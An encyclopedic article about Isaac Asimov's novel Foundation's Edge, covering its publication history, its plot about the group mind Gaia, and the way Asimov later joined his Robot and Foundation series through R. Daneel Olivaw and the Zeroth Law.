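# Foundation's Edge: Asimov's Gaia and the joining of the Robot and Foundation series

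## The older series and Asimov's return to Foundation in 1982

*Foundation's Edge* is a science fiction novel by Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), the Russian-born American biochemist and writer. Doubleday published it in the autumn of 1982 as the fourth book of his Foundation series, nearly thirty years after the third. The series follows a plan to rebuild civilisation after the fall of a galactic empire. In this novel, a politician and a mathematician on opposite sides each notice that the plan is working too well. Their searches for the cause lead them to Gaia, a planet with a single shared mind that has been secretly steering events. The book also brings in robots, which until then had belonged to a different set of Asimov's stories. Readers need to know the older books to see why Gaia and the robots are surprising.

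### The Foundation trilogy

Asimov described the series' origin in *The Story Behind the "Foundation"* (1982). On 1 August 1941, he was a 21-year-old graduate student in chemistry at Columbia University, on his way to see John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, with no plot to offer him. He opened a book of Gilbert and Sullivan plays at random, saw a picture of a soldier, and thought of military empires, then Rome, then a Galactic Empire. He had read Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* twice. Within an hour, he and Campbell had outlined a long series of connected stories. *Astounding* printed eight of them between May 1942 and January 1950, and a small firm, Gnome Press, turned them into three books: *Foundation* (1951), *Foundation and Empire* (1952) and *Second Foundation* (1953).

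The central figure is Hari Seldon, a mathematician who lives while the Empire still looks secure. He founds psychohistory, a fictional science that predicts the behaviour of very large populations statistically. It is usually compared to the physics of a gas, in which nobody can predict where one molecule will go but the pressure of the whole follows a simple law. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, drew that comparison, though he thought it a poor model of a society, in Bear, Benford and Brin's *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997), the transcript of a panel of three writers whom Asimov's estate had authorised to add novels to the series.

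Psychohistory works only under two conditions, which Asimov sets out early in *Foundation*. The population must be enormous, so that individual choices cancel out, and its people must not know what the mathematics predicts for them, because they would react to the prediction and make it wrong.

Seldon calculates that the Empire will fall whatever anyone does, and that 30,000 years of barbarism will follow. Under the Seldon Plan, that period can be cut to about 1,000 years, and he sets up two colonies of specialists to carry the plan out. The First Foundation is a public state on Terminus, a poor planet at the galaxy's rim. It is strong in physical science, and Seldon means it to become the core of a second Empire. He has chosen its position so that in each crisis its leaders have only one workable course. A recording he made before his death then plays in a vault on Terminus, and in it he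 explains what has just happened.

The Second Foundation is a secret group on Trantor, the old imperial capital. Its members know the mathematics of psychohistory and have mentalic power, the ability to sense and alter other people's thoughts and emotions. They watch over the Seldon Plan and correct deviations from it.

The Seldon Plan goes badly off course in "The Mule" (1945), the longest story Asimov had yet written and his favourite of the series. The Mule is a mutant who can reshape emotions, turning enemies into devoted followers, and he quickly conquers the First Foundation. Seldon could not have foreseen him, because psychohistory cannot predict the actions of a single person. It also depends on people responding to events in ordinary human ways, and the Mule changes those responses. In the third book the Second Foundation stops him by altering his mind. The First Foundation now knows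 that it has guardians, resents them, hunts them down and believes it has destroyed them. Only the reader learns, on the last pages, that the guardians staged their own destruction and are still at work on Trantor.

David Brin, another of the three novelists on the panel, read this sequence as Asimov arguing with himself. He argued that Asimov saw that small disturbances would wreck any scheme based on probabilities, wrote the Mule to face that problem, and offered the Second Foundation as the remedy, which Brin calls "guidance by an elite". The ideas did not come in quite that order. By Asimov's own account, the first story, begun in August 1941, already contained two Foundations, more than three years before he started on the Mule. But Brin is right about how the remedy changed the scheme, which began as a prediction about free people and by 1950 depended on a hidden few who adjust other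 people's minds.

The galaxy of the trilogy has no robots or aliens. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Asimov, Isaac*, Asimov chose to leave aliens out altogether because Campbell would not print stories in which they were superior to humanity.

### The robot stories and the Empire novels

Asimov wrote about robots in a series separate from the Foundation stories. He had begun it before he thought of the Foundation, with "Strange Playfellow" (September 1940), later retitled "Robbie". In the third robot story, "Liar!" (May 1941), he introduced the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules built into every robot's brain. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to ...". The Second requires it to obey human orders, except "where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third requires it to protect its own existence, as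 long as doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

The Laws are ranked, so a robot must refuse an order to kill a person, because the First Law outranks the Second. A robot ordered into a furnace has to go, unless its loss would hurt a person. Asimov and Campbell each credited the other with formulating the Laws. They let Asimov drop the worn-out figure of the robot as metal monster, and they supplied him with plots. In story after story a robot behaves strangely, and the explanation turns out to be an unexpected consequence of Laws that had seemed watertight. The SF Encyclopedia compares the method to a lawyer's search for loopholes. Asimov collected nine of these stories in *I, Robot* (1950).

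Two detective novels followed, *The Caves of Steel* (1954) and *The Naked Sun* (1957). Elijah Baley is a policeman from an Earth whose people live in crowded, enclosed cities and fear the open air. His partner is R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot so humanlike that strangers take him for a man; the "R." stands for robot. Daneel comes from the Spacers, descendants of earlier emigrants who live thinly spread over other planets with robots to serve them. On Solaria, where the second novel is set, robots outnumber humans by 10,000 to one. At this stage Daneel is only a detective's colleague, bound by the Laws like any other robot.

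*Pebble in the Sky* (1950), *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951) and *The Currents of Space* (1952) form a third group, set thousands of years before Seldon. They share a broad background with the Foundation stories but have no direct plot connection to them.

Asimov did not plan the robot and Foundation stories as one series, though readers who came to him late often assume he did. When he more or less gave up fiction in 1958, there was "certainly no sense" that the two could plausibly be related, according to the SF Encyclopedia. In a 1988 note, which Neil Rieck reproduces on his page *Hacker Perspective*, Asimov listed fourteen of his books as a single history of the future but warned that it was perhaps not fully consistent, "since I did not plan consistency to begin with". He added that when he wrote the first Foundation story, he had no idea he would one day unite it with the robots. He joined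 the two series in the 1980s, partly by adding a Zeroth Law of robotics that ranked above the other three.

### Doubleday's demand

By 1950 Asimov was tired of the Foundation. The series had earned him $3,641 in eight years, and he was teaching biochemistry at Boston University's medical school. Gnome Press sold few copies of the books and paid him almost nothing for them. In 1961 Doubleday forwarded him a request for the Portuguese rights, and he replied that he got no royalties on those books. His editor, Timothy Seldes, was horrified and set about buying the rights to them from Gnome. From then on the books sold steadily. In 1966 the members of the World Science Fiction Convention voted the trilogy a special Hugo Award for the best series of all time, which Asimov had been sure Tolkien would win.

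The three books were successful, but they cover only a little over 300 of the Plan's 1,000 years, and readers wrote in to ask for the rest, some politely and some with threats. Asimov's friend Lester del Rey, also a science fiction writer, nagged him with plot ideas and told Doubleday that he would write the continuation himself if Asimov refused. In 1973 Asimov wrote fourteen pages of a novel titled "Lightning Rod", then put them away. When another editor suggested a Foundation novel in 1977, he wrote a 640,000-word autobiography instead.

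In January 1981 Doubleday stopped asking Asimov for a novel and insisted on one. Betty Prashker, a senior editor, told him that he was going to sign a contract with an advance of $50,000, half on signature and half on delivery. Asimov protested that this was far too much. He proposed a clause under which he would get no money until he had started writing, but Prashker replied that he would then never start. That night the science fiction editor, Pat LoBrutto, telephoned to make clear that the firm wanted a Foundation novel. Asimov signed on 5 February.

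Asimov told the story twice, and the versions differ a little. In the foreword to the next book, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he recalled an offer of ten times his usual advance. In the 1982 essay he put his average advance at about $3,000, which makes the offer nearer seventeen times that. He also wrote in the foreword that Doubleday told him to write 140,000 words. In the essay, his editor, Hugh O'Neill, tells him to let the book find its own length, and Asimov settles on 140,000 himself. The essay deserves more trust on both points because he wrote it within months of finishing the novel, before it had its final title.

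Before starting, Asimov had to reread the trilogy, which he had not opened in thirty years, and it alarmed him. He kept waiting for something to happen, but the three volumes seemed to consist entirely of people thinking and talking, and he nearly gave the money back. He says that a passage he came across by chance saved the project. In it, the critic James Gunn argued that action and romance had little to do with the trilogy's success, and that its appeal lay in a "detective-story fascination with the permutations and reversals of ideas". Asimov knew he could supply that in a new book.

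On 10 June 1981 Asimov took out the fourteen old pages, liked them, and carried on from page 15. He no longer remembered where the story had been heading in 1973, but he now had an ending in mind. This time he wanted one continuous story, whereas each of the older books had combined at least two. He could also use ideas that had not been available to him in the 1940s, including black holes and electronic computers. He handed in the last part of the manuscript on 25 March 1982. He had written "The End (for now)" under the final line, and he admitted that he had left one "glaring little item" unexplained, which suggested a sequel.

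### Publication and reception

Some reference pages date the novel to June 1982, which cannot be right, because the first Doubleday printing carries a production code for September of that year, according to the online bibliography Author Wars under *Foundation's Edge*. Its entry for a signed limited edition says that Doubleday's review slip gave 8 October as the planned publication date, while the US Catalog of Copyright Entries lists 20 September. The copyright entry is the best evidence for formal publication. Asimov's own date of October fits the time when most readers could buy the book. It was in its sixth week on The New York Times (1982) bestseller list of 21 November, so if the run was unbroken, it first appeared there around 17 October.

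*Foundation's Edge* stood fifth on the list that week, two places above *2010*, Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to an earlier success of his own. By Asimov's count it spent twenty-five weeks on the list, to his "utter astonishment", since none of his books had ever done so well. A University of Virginia table of bestselling fiction ranks the novel twelfth for 1982. Doubleday promptly signed him up for more.

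*Foundation's Edge* won the Hugo for best novel at the 1983 convention in Baltimore, where the other finalists included Clarke, Robert Heinlein and Gene Wolfe (The Hugo Awards, *1983 Hugo Awards*). It also won that year's Locus Award for science fiction novel (Science Fiction Awards Database, *Locus Awards 1983*). It was nominated for the Nebula, which professional writers vote on and their association, SFWA, gives, but did not win (SFWA, *Foundation's Edge*).

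Critics have been more divided than voters. An anonymous reviewer in Kirkus Reviews (1982) thought *Foundation's Edge* "may well be the best yet", faithful to the trilogy in spirit and more mature in style. The reviewer found the start slow but thought the "rather talky narrative" grew into gripping drama, with plenty of twists and some mellow humour, and called the book "a grandmasterly performance". The later SF Encyclopedia entry is much less favourable. It covers all six of the long novels with which Asimov joined his series between 1982 and 1993. According to the entry, they sold enormously well but disappointed some readers, who found the style too relaxed and the action ponderous. The entry also criticises their "logorrheic talking-head protagonists".

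Both critics noticed the talk, but only one objected to it. Talk alone cannot explain the difference, because Asimov had also found nothing but talk in the trilogy and had kept reading. The scale had changed, with the new novel spreading a single puzzle over nearly three times the 50,000 words of "The Mule."

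## Gaia and the hidden control of both Foundations

In the year 498 of the Foundation's calendar, the people of Terminus settle a quarrel over whether to move their capital away from the galaxy's rim, deciding to keep it there. In a recording then played in the vault, Seldon congratulates them on exactly that decision. Golan Trevize, a recently elected councilman, takes this as a sign that something is badly wrong.

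### A plan with no errors in it

In the first two chapters, Trevize reasons that the Second Foundation must still exist and must be controlling Terminus. The Mule wrecked the Seldon Plan almost two centuries earlier, and only the Second Foundation could have repaired it. Everyone on Terminus believes that their ancestors destroyed the Second Foundation. Yet a speech recorded by Seldon, who died five centuries ago, has just described the latest political crisis correctly. Trevize thinks the Plan could not have returned to its course by itself, so the Second Foundation must have corrected it.

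Trevize says so in public, and Mayor Harla Branno arrests him. She agrees with him, though he takes her for a complacent official, and has kept quiet because people who can alter minds could remove the knowledge from her government. She gives him a choice between life in prison on an invented treason charge and a voyage in a new, very fast ship. His companion is Janov Pelorat, an elderly historian who wants to find Earth, humanity's forgotten home world. That search is a cover for Trevize's real job, which is to find the Second Foundation. Branno hopes he will act as a lightning rod, drawing its attention while she prepares her own move. "Lightning Rod" was also Asimov's title for the pages he put away in 1973. Trevize's former friend Munn Li Compor follows in another ship, reporting to Branno and, secretly, to Trantor.

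On Trantor, in chapter 5, another young man makes the same argument about the Second Foundation itself. Stor Gendibal, one of the twelve Speakers who run it, tells their leader, First Speaker Quindor Shandess, that the Plan has become meaningless because it is working perfectly. Psychohistory predicts averages, so small departures from the forecast should appear all the time. The Second Foundation had many to correct after the Mule, but now there are none. Gendibal knows his colleagues are not skilled enough to have achieved this, so he concludes that some other group must be making finer corrections than they can. The Second Foundation calls these people the Anti-Mules because they seem to have the Mule's powers and use them to protect the Plan.

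Trevize attributes the miracle to the Second Foundation, but Gendibal, who belongs to it, knows that it cannot be the whole explanation. In *Foundation's Edge by Isaac Asimov*, Wimmer and Wilkins treat the men as two sides of one coin, and Wimmer doubts that Asimov could have made them very different even if he had wanted to. That may be true, but the likeness is useful because a reader who has accepted Trevize's argument has to accept Gendibal's too, and may begin to wonder whether the series of controllers stops there. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* presents both men's reasoning as vindication of its critic's long-held view that five centuries of random variation would leave Seldon's original forecast almost useless.

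### The proof in Novi's mind

The other Speakers do not want to hear it. By chapter 10 they are close to expelling Gendibal, and one of them, Delora Delarmi, sees a chance to gain power at his expense. He wins them over by bringing in Sura Novi, a farmwoman of the Hamish, the country people who have farmed Trantor since the imperial city fell. She can barely read, and she dreams of becoming a "scowler", the Hamish word for a Second Foundation scholar. Her mind is so simple and orderly that any tampering shows. Gendibal points out one minute change in it, far subtler than anything a Speaker could have made, and his colleagues, who are telepaths, can check it for themselves. They send him after Trevize and let him take Novi along, since he can watch her mind for signs of outside interference.

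Nobody asks how such convenient evidence of the Anti-Mules' existence came to be on Trantor. The evidence is Novi, who is one of their agents. According to the *Foundation's Edge* page of TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, they put her there to lure a Speaker to them.

Gendibal's great fear is that the Anti-Mules will let others build the Second Empire and then step in as its real rulers. Wilkins finds this remarkable, since the Second Foundation intends to do exactly that. He also argues that Branno and Gendibal would have been wiser to leave a working plan alone, and that ambition drives them to investigate. He is right about the hypocrisy and the ambition, but Gendibal has grounds for his suspicion, because the Anti-Mules do have their own purpose, which excludes the Second Empire.

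By the time their ships converge, everyone holds part of the truth.

| | What they have right | What they have wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public on Terminus | The Plan is on course. | They think the Second Foundation is dead and that the Plan needs no help. |
| Trevize | The Second Foundation survives. | He thinks it is in overall control, and he expects his search to end at Earth. |
| Branno | The Second Foundation survives and is based on Trantor. | She thinks that exiling Trevize was her own scheme and that her new shield protects her from mental control. |
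| Gendibal | Somebody is steering the Second Foundation. | He thinks that the Anti-Mules are enemies and that Novi is a harmless peasant. |
| The Anti-Mules | They have steered all the others. | They cannot explain who removed the records of Earth from the library on Trantor. |

According to TV Tropes, the Anti-Mules manipulated the Second Foundation, which in turn manipulated the First Foundation into sending Trevize away in a ship made for the purpose.

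### A planet with one mind

Pelorat supplies the destination, a world called Gaia somewhere in the region of the planet Sayshell. He has found that the name means "Earth" in some ancient language. A professor on Sayshell reluctantly gives the travellers Gaia's position, which appears in none of the galaxy's catalogues. When they approach, a force from an orbiting station seizes their ship, and a young woman named Blissenobiarella, known as Bliss, comes aboard. Asimov has let the reader suspect an alien power up to this point, and the reviewer in Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread* was a little disappointed to meet "a mental union of pacifists" instead.

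In chapter 17 Bliss and an elder called Dom explain to the visitors that everything on Gaia shares in one consciousness. Human beings share in it most, other living things to varying degrees, and the rocks, soil and air least. Bliss can therefore say that she is Gaia, and so are the rabbits in the grass. Ordinary pronouns do not suit this shared identity, so the Gaians have several of their own to show how far a speaker means herself and how far the planet. With strangers they use "I/we/Gaia".

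The people of Gaia are still individuals, with their own personalities. They can disagree with the planet as a whole, and they earn prestige for what they do. They add syllables to their names as they age and achieve things, and Dom's name has reached 253. Once a year, on his birthday, his full name runs through every mind on the planet. Gaia makes important decisions with some input from every part of itself, which TV Tropes calls an ultimate form of direct democracy. That comparison is generous, because voters in a democracy do not share a mind. Wimmer gives a better description, in which Gaians can act largely as separate people but have a common conscience, so that nobody can mistreat another without painful consequences.

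A single Gaian has enough mentalic power to sense and adjust emotions, though Gaians prefer to use it as little as possible. Acting together, they can affect minds across astronomical distances. They also place agents, such as Novi, on other worlds. It is less clear how much Novi knows about her own part. TV Tropes describes her simplicity as a pose, while Wilkins holds that even she is unaware of the deception. His reading fits the plot better, because she has lived among telepaths who routinely search minds, and honestly believing she is a farmwoman is much safer there than pretending to be one.

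The Mule, the mutant of the older books, also turns out to be from Gaia. He went wrong and left, and Gaia admits that it was irresponsible to let him go. His origin explains where his powers came from, and it may explain why he never attacked Sayshell, which was close to his old home. The name "Anti-Mules" is more apt than Gendibal knows, because the planet that repaired the Mule's damage also produced him. The Mule's career counts against the idea that sharing a mind makes people gentle, because the shared conscience restrains Gaians only while they share it. By TV Tropes' account, millions died when his forces laid waste to the planet Tazenda only because he thought the Second Foundation might be there.

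### Where the idea may have come from

Asimov had written about a planetary mind thirty-two years before *Foundation's Edge*. In "Misbegotten Missionary" (1950), later retitled "Green Patches", explorers land on a world where all the plants and animals form one organism. It pities the visitors as "life fragments" and sets out to make them whole, beginning with their unborn young. The captain finds out and destroys his ship with everyone aboard. A second expedition unknowingly carries home a piece of the organism disguised as a length of wire, which burns up by chance when the airlock opens. The ship's scientist is glad to be back in the anarchy of Earth. The critic Damon Knight complained in *In Search of Wonder* (1967) that the story raised a delicate problem of values but ignored it. The problem is whether joining such a mind would be a rescue or a kind of death, and Asimov made it central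 to *Foundation's Edge*.

A second forerunner is "The Last Question" (1956), which Asimov considered his best story. Reger, in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, cites it as proof that the collective mind was not new to Asimov in the 1980s. Over trillions of years, people keep asking a computer how to stop the universe running down. By a late episode humanity has become a single mind called Man, which then merges with the computer, and the combined being restarts creation with the words "Let there be light!" This merging of minds is as ambitious as Galaxia, Gaia's plan to extend its shared consciousness to the whole galaxy. But Reger also stresses that Gaians keep their individual awareness, and there is little sign of that in Man.

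The name Gaia may have come from the British chemist James Lovelock's hypothesis that living things act together with the air, the soil and the surface rocks as a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. In *A new look at life on Earth* (1979), he called his search for Gaia an attempt to find "the largest living creature on Earth". TV Tropes derives the name of Asimov's planet from this hypothesis but cites no remark by Asimov to support it. The dates allow it, since he wrote nearly all of the novel in 1981 and 1982. But Gaia was the Greek earth goddess long before Lovelock used the name, and Pelorat's explanation of it relies only on the goddess. Asimov's Gaia also differs greatly from Lovelock's, which regulates itself without having to think. Asimov's is conscious, holds opinions and pursues its own policy towards other worlds. David Brin, in the panel discussion by Bear and colleagues,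 compared Galaxia instead with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's idea that humanity will merge into a godhead, but the resemblance is not evidence that Asimov took the idea from Teilhard.

### A First Law for all life

Gaia is strong enough to impose Galaxia on everyone, but it holds back because of how it was founded. Near the end of the book, Novi explains that robots helped to found Gaia thousands of years ago, and that the founders learned from them to apply the Three Laws to life in general. Asimov did not name the robot responsible, R. Daneel Olivaw, until the sequel. TV Tropes quotes Novi's wording of the First Law: "Gaia may not harm life or, through inaction, allow life to come to harm." She says that Gaia has followed it throughout its history and "can do no other".

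Asimov keeps both halves of the robots' First Law. The main change, from "a human being" to "life", makes the rule far harder to obey. A robot in the early stories usually has a particular person in front of it and can tell whether that person is about to get hurt. Gaia has to add up harm to people, animals and plants across a galaxy, over centuries.

Novi explains that Gaia is powerful enough to take any of the courses open to it but has no permitted way to choose between them. Forcing Galaxia on a galaxy that has not asked for it might harm enormous numbers of living things, so the first half of the rule forbids it. If Gaia does nothing, the two Foundations will fight for control and either would build a bad empire, so the second half of the rule forbids inaction. Gaia could back one Foundation against the other, but it cannot tell which choice would do less damage.

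In the novel, Gaia needs a person to make the decision because its own rule will not let it do so. It chooses Trevize, who has an unusual gift for reaching the right conclusion from too little evidence, and leaves his mind untouched so that the judgement will be his own. TV Tropes adds another motive, that Gaia does not trust its own bias in favour of Galaxia. Joseph Miller, who chaired the panel, compared Trevize to the observer in quantum mechanics, whose measurement turns several possible outcomes into one.

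The solution depends on a generous reading of the rule. Gaia is not allowed to force an outcome, but it has chosen the judge, the options and the place, and has spent years maneuvering people to bring them together. It evidently does not count any of this as harm.

### The stand-off

The meeting takes place in space near Gaia. Branno arrives in a warship with a shield that the First Foundation has secretly developed to block mentalic power. She means to destroy the Second Foundation and found the Second Empire five centuries early. Gendibal faces her in a small cruiser, drawing on the pooled minds of his colleagues on Trantor. His power cannot get through her shield, and he cannot safely let up. Novi then reveals that she is part of Gaia and adds its strength to the struggle, so that none of the three parties can win or withdraw until Trevize acts.

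In chapter 19 each side puts its case to Trevize. Branno offers free will, with humanity making its own way and living with the results. Gendibal offers peace under the guidance of a trained few. In a speech that Amazing Stories quotes, Novi attacks both before offering Gaia's alternative, Galaxia. She says an empire in the style of Terminus would be military, "established by strife, maintained by strife, and eventually destroyed by strife", and one in the style of Trantor would be paternalistic and "in perpetual living death by calculation". The reviewer suspects that Asimov rigged the debate, since none of the cases is as good as it could be. Gaia certainly has an advantage, since it is the only side that describes its rivals' futures as well as its own.

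Trevize gives his answer through his ship's computer, which responds to his thoughts when he lays his hands on the two hand outlines on its control panel. Whichever side he supports will have the strength to overcome the other two. He chooses Gaia, for reasons he gives only afterwards and does not fully trust.

Gaia then adjusts the minds of the losers, Branno and Gendibal. Each goes home believing in a modest victory, and neither remembers that Gaia exists. The rule about harm allows this because its wording protects life but does not mention truth or consent. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* finds the plot repetitive, counting this as the third time in the series that a humble character proves to be a powerful telepath and the second time that the lesser party forgets who controls it. Gaia also leaves Gendibal newly eager to develop the experiments in joining minds that the Second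 Foundation has begun. Novi goes back to Trantor with him to encourage that work.

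## How the novel joins the Robot and Foundation series

Novi's statement to Trevize that robots taught Gaia its First Law connects the Robot and Foundation series, which Asimov had kept apart for forty years. He had prepared for this with scattered allusions to his older books, mostly in the form of legends. His characters live some 20,000 years after the age of robots and know only garbled stories about it, so he could refer to the older books without having to be consistent with them.

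### The links in the 1982 text

Much of what readers now remember about the merger comes from later novels. In 1982 Asimov committed himself to rather little.

| Link in *Foundation's Edge* | Older work | What it establishes in 1982 | What later novels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legend of two waves of settlers, the first with robots and the second without | The Baley novels | Humanity once had robots, and the societies that relied on them failed. | The first wave were the Spacers. |
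| Compor's tale of a radioactive Earth | *Pebble in the Sky* | The Empire novels and the Foundation stories share one history. | A robot allowed Earth to become radioactive. |
| Dom's story of the Eternals | *The End of Eternity* | Gaia has a legend about beings who chose humanity's history. | Very little. |
| The Three Laws | All the robot stories | Gaia's rule about harm comes from robots. | The Zeroth Law |
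| The missing records of Earth | None | Somebody removed them, and Gaia does not know who. | Daneel was responsible. |
| Trevize's suspicion that robots are still at work | None | Nothing certain | He was right. |

Compor's tale is the most exact of these. In Wimmer and Wilkins's discussion, Wilkins identifies it as the plot of *Pebble in the Sky*, in which the people of a decaying, radioactive Earth try to strike back at the whole Empire. Readers had generally assumed that the Empire novels and the Foundation stories belonged together, but no story had confirmed it before *Foundation's Edge*.

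Dom's story is the loosest of the novel's links to the earlier books. In *The End of Eternity* (1955), people called Eternals live outside time and secretly rewrite seven million years of history to make humanity as happy as possible. Dom describes them as robots who gave up this work of their own accord, but in the older book they are fallible humans who do not exactly stop by choice. Wimmer mentions that Asimov agreed the allusion did not quite work. Asimov left *The End of Eternity* out of the list of his future history he made in 1988, although Rieck, who reproduces the list in *Hacker Perspective*, heard from a fan that a magazine had printed a version that began with that book.

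It is unclear how much of the merger Asimov had planned by 1982. According to SciFi Mind's review of *Foundation's Edge*, he told readers in the afterword that the novel's talk of robots pointed to his robot stories. The reviewer believes he was deep in a project to unite all his major works. Asimov's later statements suggest a more gradual decision. In his memoir *I. Asimov* (1994), he placed the plan for a bridge between the series after the success of *The Robots of Dawn* (1983). As late as 1986, in the foreword to *Foundation and Earth*, he described the two robot novels he had just written as "part of another series", though he may have been protecting a surprise, because Daneel appears at the end of that book. By 1982 Asimov had decided that his galaxy once had robots, but nothing in *Foundation's Edge* requires Daneel, the Zeroth Law or a robot behind Hari Seldon, so he could work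 those out later.

### Two robot novels

Asimov joined the two series by adding to both. After *Foundation's Edge*, he wrote two robot novels, then another novel about Trevize, then two prequels about Seldon. In the order of the story, *The Robots of Dawn* and *Robots and Empire* come first, followed by the prequels, the original trilogy, and *Foundation's Edge*, which is the second-to-last book.

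*The Robots of Dawn* (1983) was the first Baley novel in twenty-six years. Baley investigates the destruction of a humanlike robot on Aurora, the leading Spacer world. The case stems from a political quarrel over whether the Spacers, with their robots, or Earth's people, without any, will settle the rest of the galaxy. The novel thus tells the legend of the two waves from a time before that settlement. Asimov also introduces R. Giskard Reventlov, a robot who keeps his mentalic power secret, and has a roboticist on Aurora speculate about a future science called psychohistory. Wilkins adds that the novel was the first to explicitly connect the Baley books to the older stories about Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of *I, Robot*.

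*Robots and Empire* (1985) takes place two centuries later. Baley is long dead, and emigrants from Earth, the Settlers, are spreading through space. Kelden Amadiro, a Spacer whom Baley once humiliated, intends to destroy Earth with a device that speeds up the natural radioactive decay in its crust. Daneel and Giskard discover the plan, but the First Law forbids them to stop him by harming him.

As he was dying, Baley told Daneel that a single life is one thread in the tapestry of humanity. From this Daneel derives the Zeroth Law, under which a robot must not harm humanity as a whole or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm. The Zeroth Law ranks above the First Law, so a robot may now hurt a person if humanity's safety requires it.

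The idea was not entirely new. According to Asimov Reviews, a site that covers his books one by one, it is implicit in the robot stories from "Liar!" onwards. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which Reger discusses, is a clearer precedent. In that story, the Machines that manage the world's economy quietly sideline the movements that oppose them, for the good of humanity. In a passage from *The Naked Sun* quoted in *Hacker Perspective*, Baley tells Daneel that a detective has to protect mankind as a whole, just as a robot has to protect an individual. When Baley asks whether he sees, Daneel replies, "I do not, Partner Elijah." He comes to see it only in a book published twenty-eight years later.

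The Zeroth Law is very hard to apply because harm to humanity may take centuries to show, whereas a robot can tell when a person is about to fall off a roof. Anyone who means to obey the law therefore needs a way to predict what large populations will do. Giskard starts looking for one in the same novel and begins to work out an early form of psychohistory. This connects the two series, because robots who accept responsibility for humanity need Seldon's science thousands of years before he develops it.

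The climax is set at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania site of a real nuclear accident in 1979. Giskard stops Amadiro by altering his mind. Amadiro's accomplice, Levular Mandamus, then claims he had wanted the radioactivity to rise over many decades, not a few years, and Giskard lets him go ahead. Giskard believes people must abandon Earth if they are to fill the galaxy, and a slow poisoning gives them time to leave. Reger attributes this reasoning to both robots, but Giskard is the one who acts on it. He knows he has broken the First Law and cannot be sure that humanity will benefit, and the conflict destroys his brain. Before it fails, he passes his mentalic power to Daneel.

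The device also let Asimov correct an old mistake. In his Empire novels of the early 1950s, he blamed Earth's radioactivity on nuclear war. He later realised, as Asimov Reviews explains, that a war could not plausibly make the planet's crust radioactive. For readers who return to *Pebble in the Sky*, its dying Earth is now the result of a robot's decision rather than human folly.

### Daneel behind Gaia and Seldon

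In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Trevize searches for Earth and visits what is left of three Spacer worlds on the way. Packs of wild dogs roam an abandoned Aurora. On Solaria, about 1,500 people live alone on vast estates and can hardly bear one another's presence. Melpomenia has lost nearly all its air. Earth itself is too radioactive for life, but Daneel is waiting on the Moon.

In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Gaia seemed to be the last of the hidden controllers, but *Foundation and Earth* (1986) reveals that the robot Daneel Olivaw brought it about. Daneel, who is about 20,000 years old and has designed himself several new brains, tells Trevize that he has watched over humanity since Baley's time and was responsible for psychohistory as well as Gaia. Both were attempts to deal with a defect in the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity but gives it no way to calculate what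 would do so. Psychohistory would allow him to make that calculation. Galaxia would make it much easier, because humanity would become one living thing, and an injury to it would be as real as an injury to a person.

*Prelude to Foundation* (1988) goes back to Seldon's youth. While visiting Trantor, the young mathematician has shown that psychohistory is possible in theory, but he doubts that anyone could use it. A journalist named Chetter Hummin urges him to try, and helps him escape from Eto Demerzel, the Emperor's powerful chief minister. Seldon flees through one strange district of the city after another and eventually learns that Hummin and Demerzel are both Daneel. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* found the revelation effective but noted as a drawback that about half of the dangers turn out to be fake, because Demerzel was giving a promising young academic a suitable "Grand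 Tour". Seldon's protector on the journey, Dors Venabili, whom he later marries, is also a robot.

*Forward the Foundation* (1993), published after Asimov's death, follows Seldon into old age. The SF Encyclopedia suggests that the prequels may have damaged his mythic status. This makes sense because the trilogy presents him as a recorded voice who has apparently thought of everything, while the prequels show him working through research problems on a project that a robot needed someone to finish.

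### An Empire without robots

The merger left Asimov with a gap of many thousands of years to explain. His Robot and Foundation books shared some technology, including blasters, neuronic whips and the Jump through hyperspace. But the Foundation books had no robots, and the reviewer at Asimov Reviews, who grew up with both series, thought the natural explanation was that the two series took place in separate universes.

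Asimov links the two series through the Spacers, who let robots do everything for them, stopped taking risks and died out. The Settlers travelled without robots and settled the galaxy. Daneel and the few remaining robots then withdrew from sight and worked through people who did not know it.

This explains why the Settlers took no robots with them, but not why nobody on millions of worlds built one afterwards. Ansible's *Dangerous Thoughts*, a comic essay on the problem, complains that Asimov could offer only "galaxy-wide conspiracy and mind control", which it compares to blaming the Templars. It proposes that people banned robots as a health hazard. Asimov's robots think by creating and destroying positrons, and a positron and an electron produce gamma rays when they destroy each other, so a thinking robot would expose anyone nearby to radiation.

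On the panel of novelists that Bear and colleagues published, Brin asked why 15,000 years of Empire had produced no robots when they had been easy enough to make on primitive Earth. His solution was that the robots had designed imperial society to discourage invention. Vain aristocrats believe that they rule, while an honest, unimaginative civil service on the Chinese model governs. Gifted people compete for academic honours, and the system rewards eccentrics for revealing themselves so that it can keep them out of the way. Benford liked the scheme enough to put it into the first hundred pages of his novel *Foundation's Fear* (1997).

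This clever repair is not Asimov's. He never wrote the story of how the robots disappeared, the most important event in the merger. In his 1988 note he said there was room for a book between *Robots and Empire* and *The Currents of Space*, where that story would belong, but he died four years later without having written it.

The missing records of Earth raise a similar difficulty. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* asks how anyone could remove every mention of the planet from 25 million worlds, down to the films and trivia games, and why Daneel would bother. He could have stationed Gaians around the solar system to turn visitors away, or moved somewhere less famous, such as empty Aurora. The same critic "thought he'd lost his mind" on first hearing that Asimov had put Daneel behind the Empire, but came to admire the construction. Asimov turned the biggest obstacle to the merger,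 the lack of robots, into the central puzzle of the new books.

### Why Asimov did it

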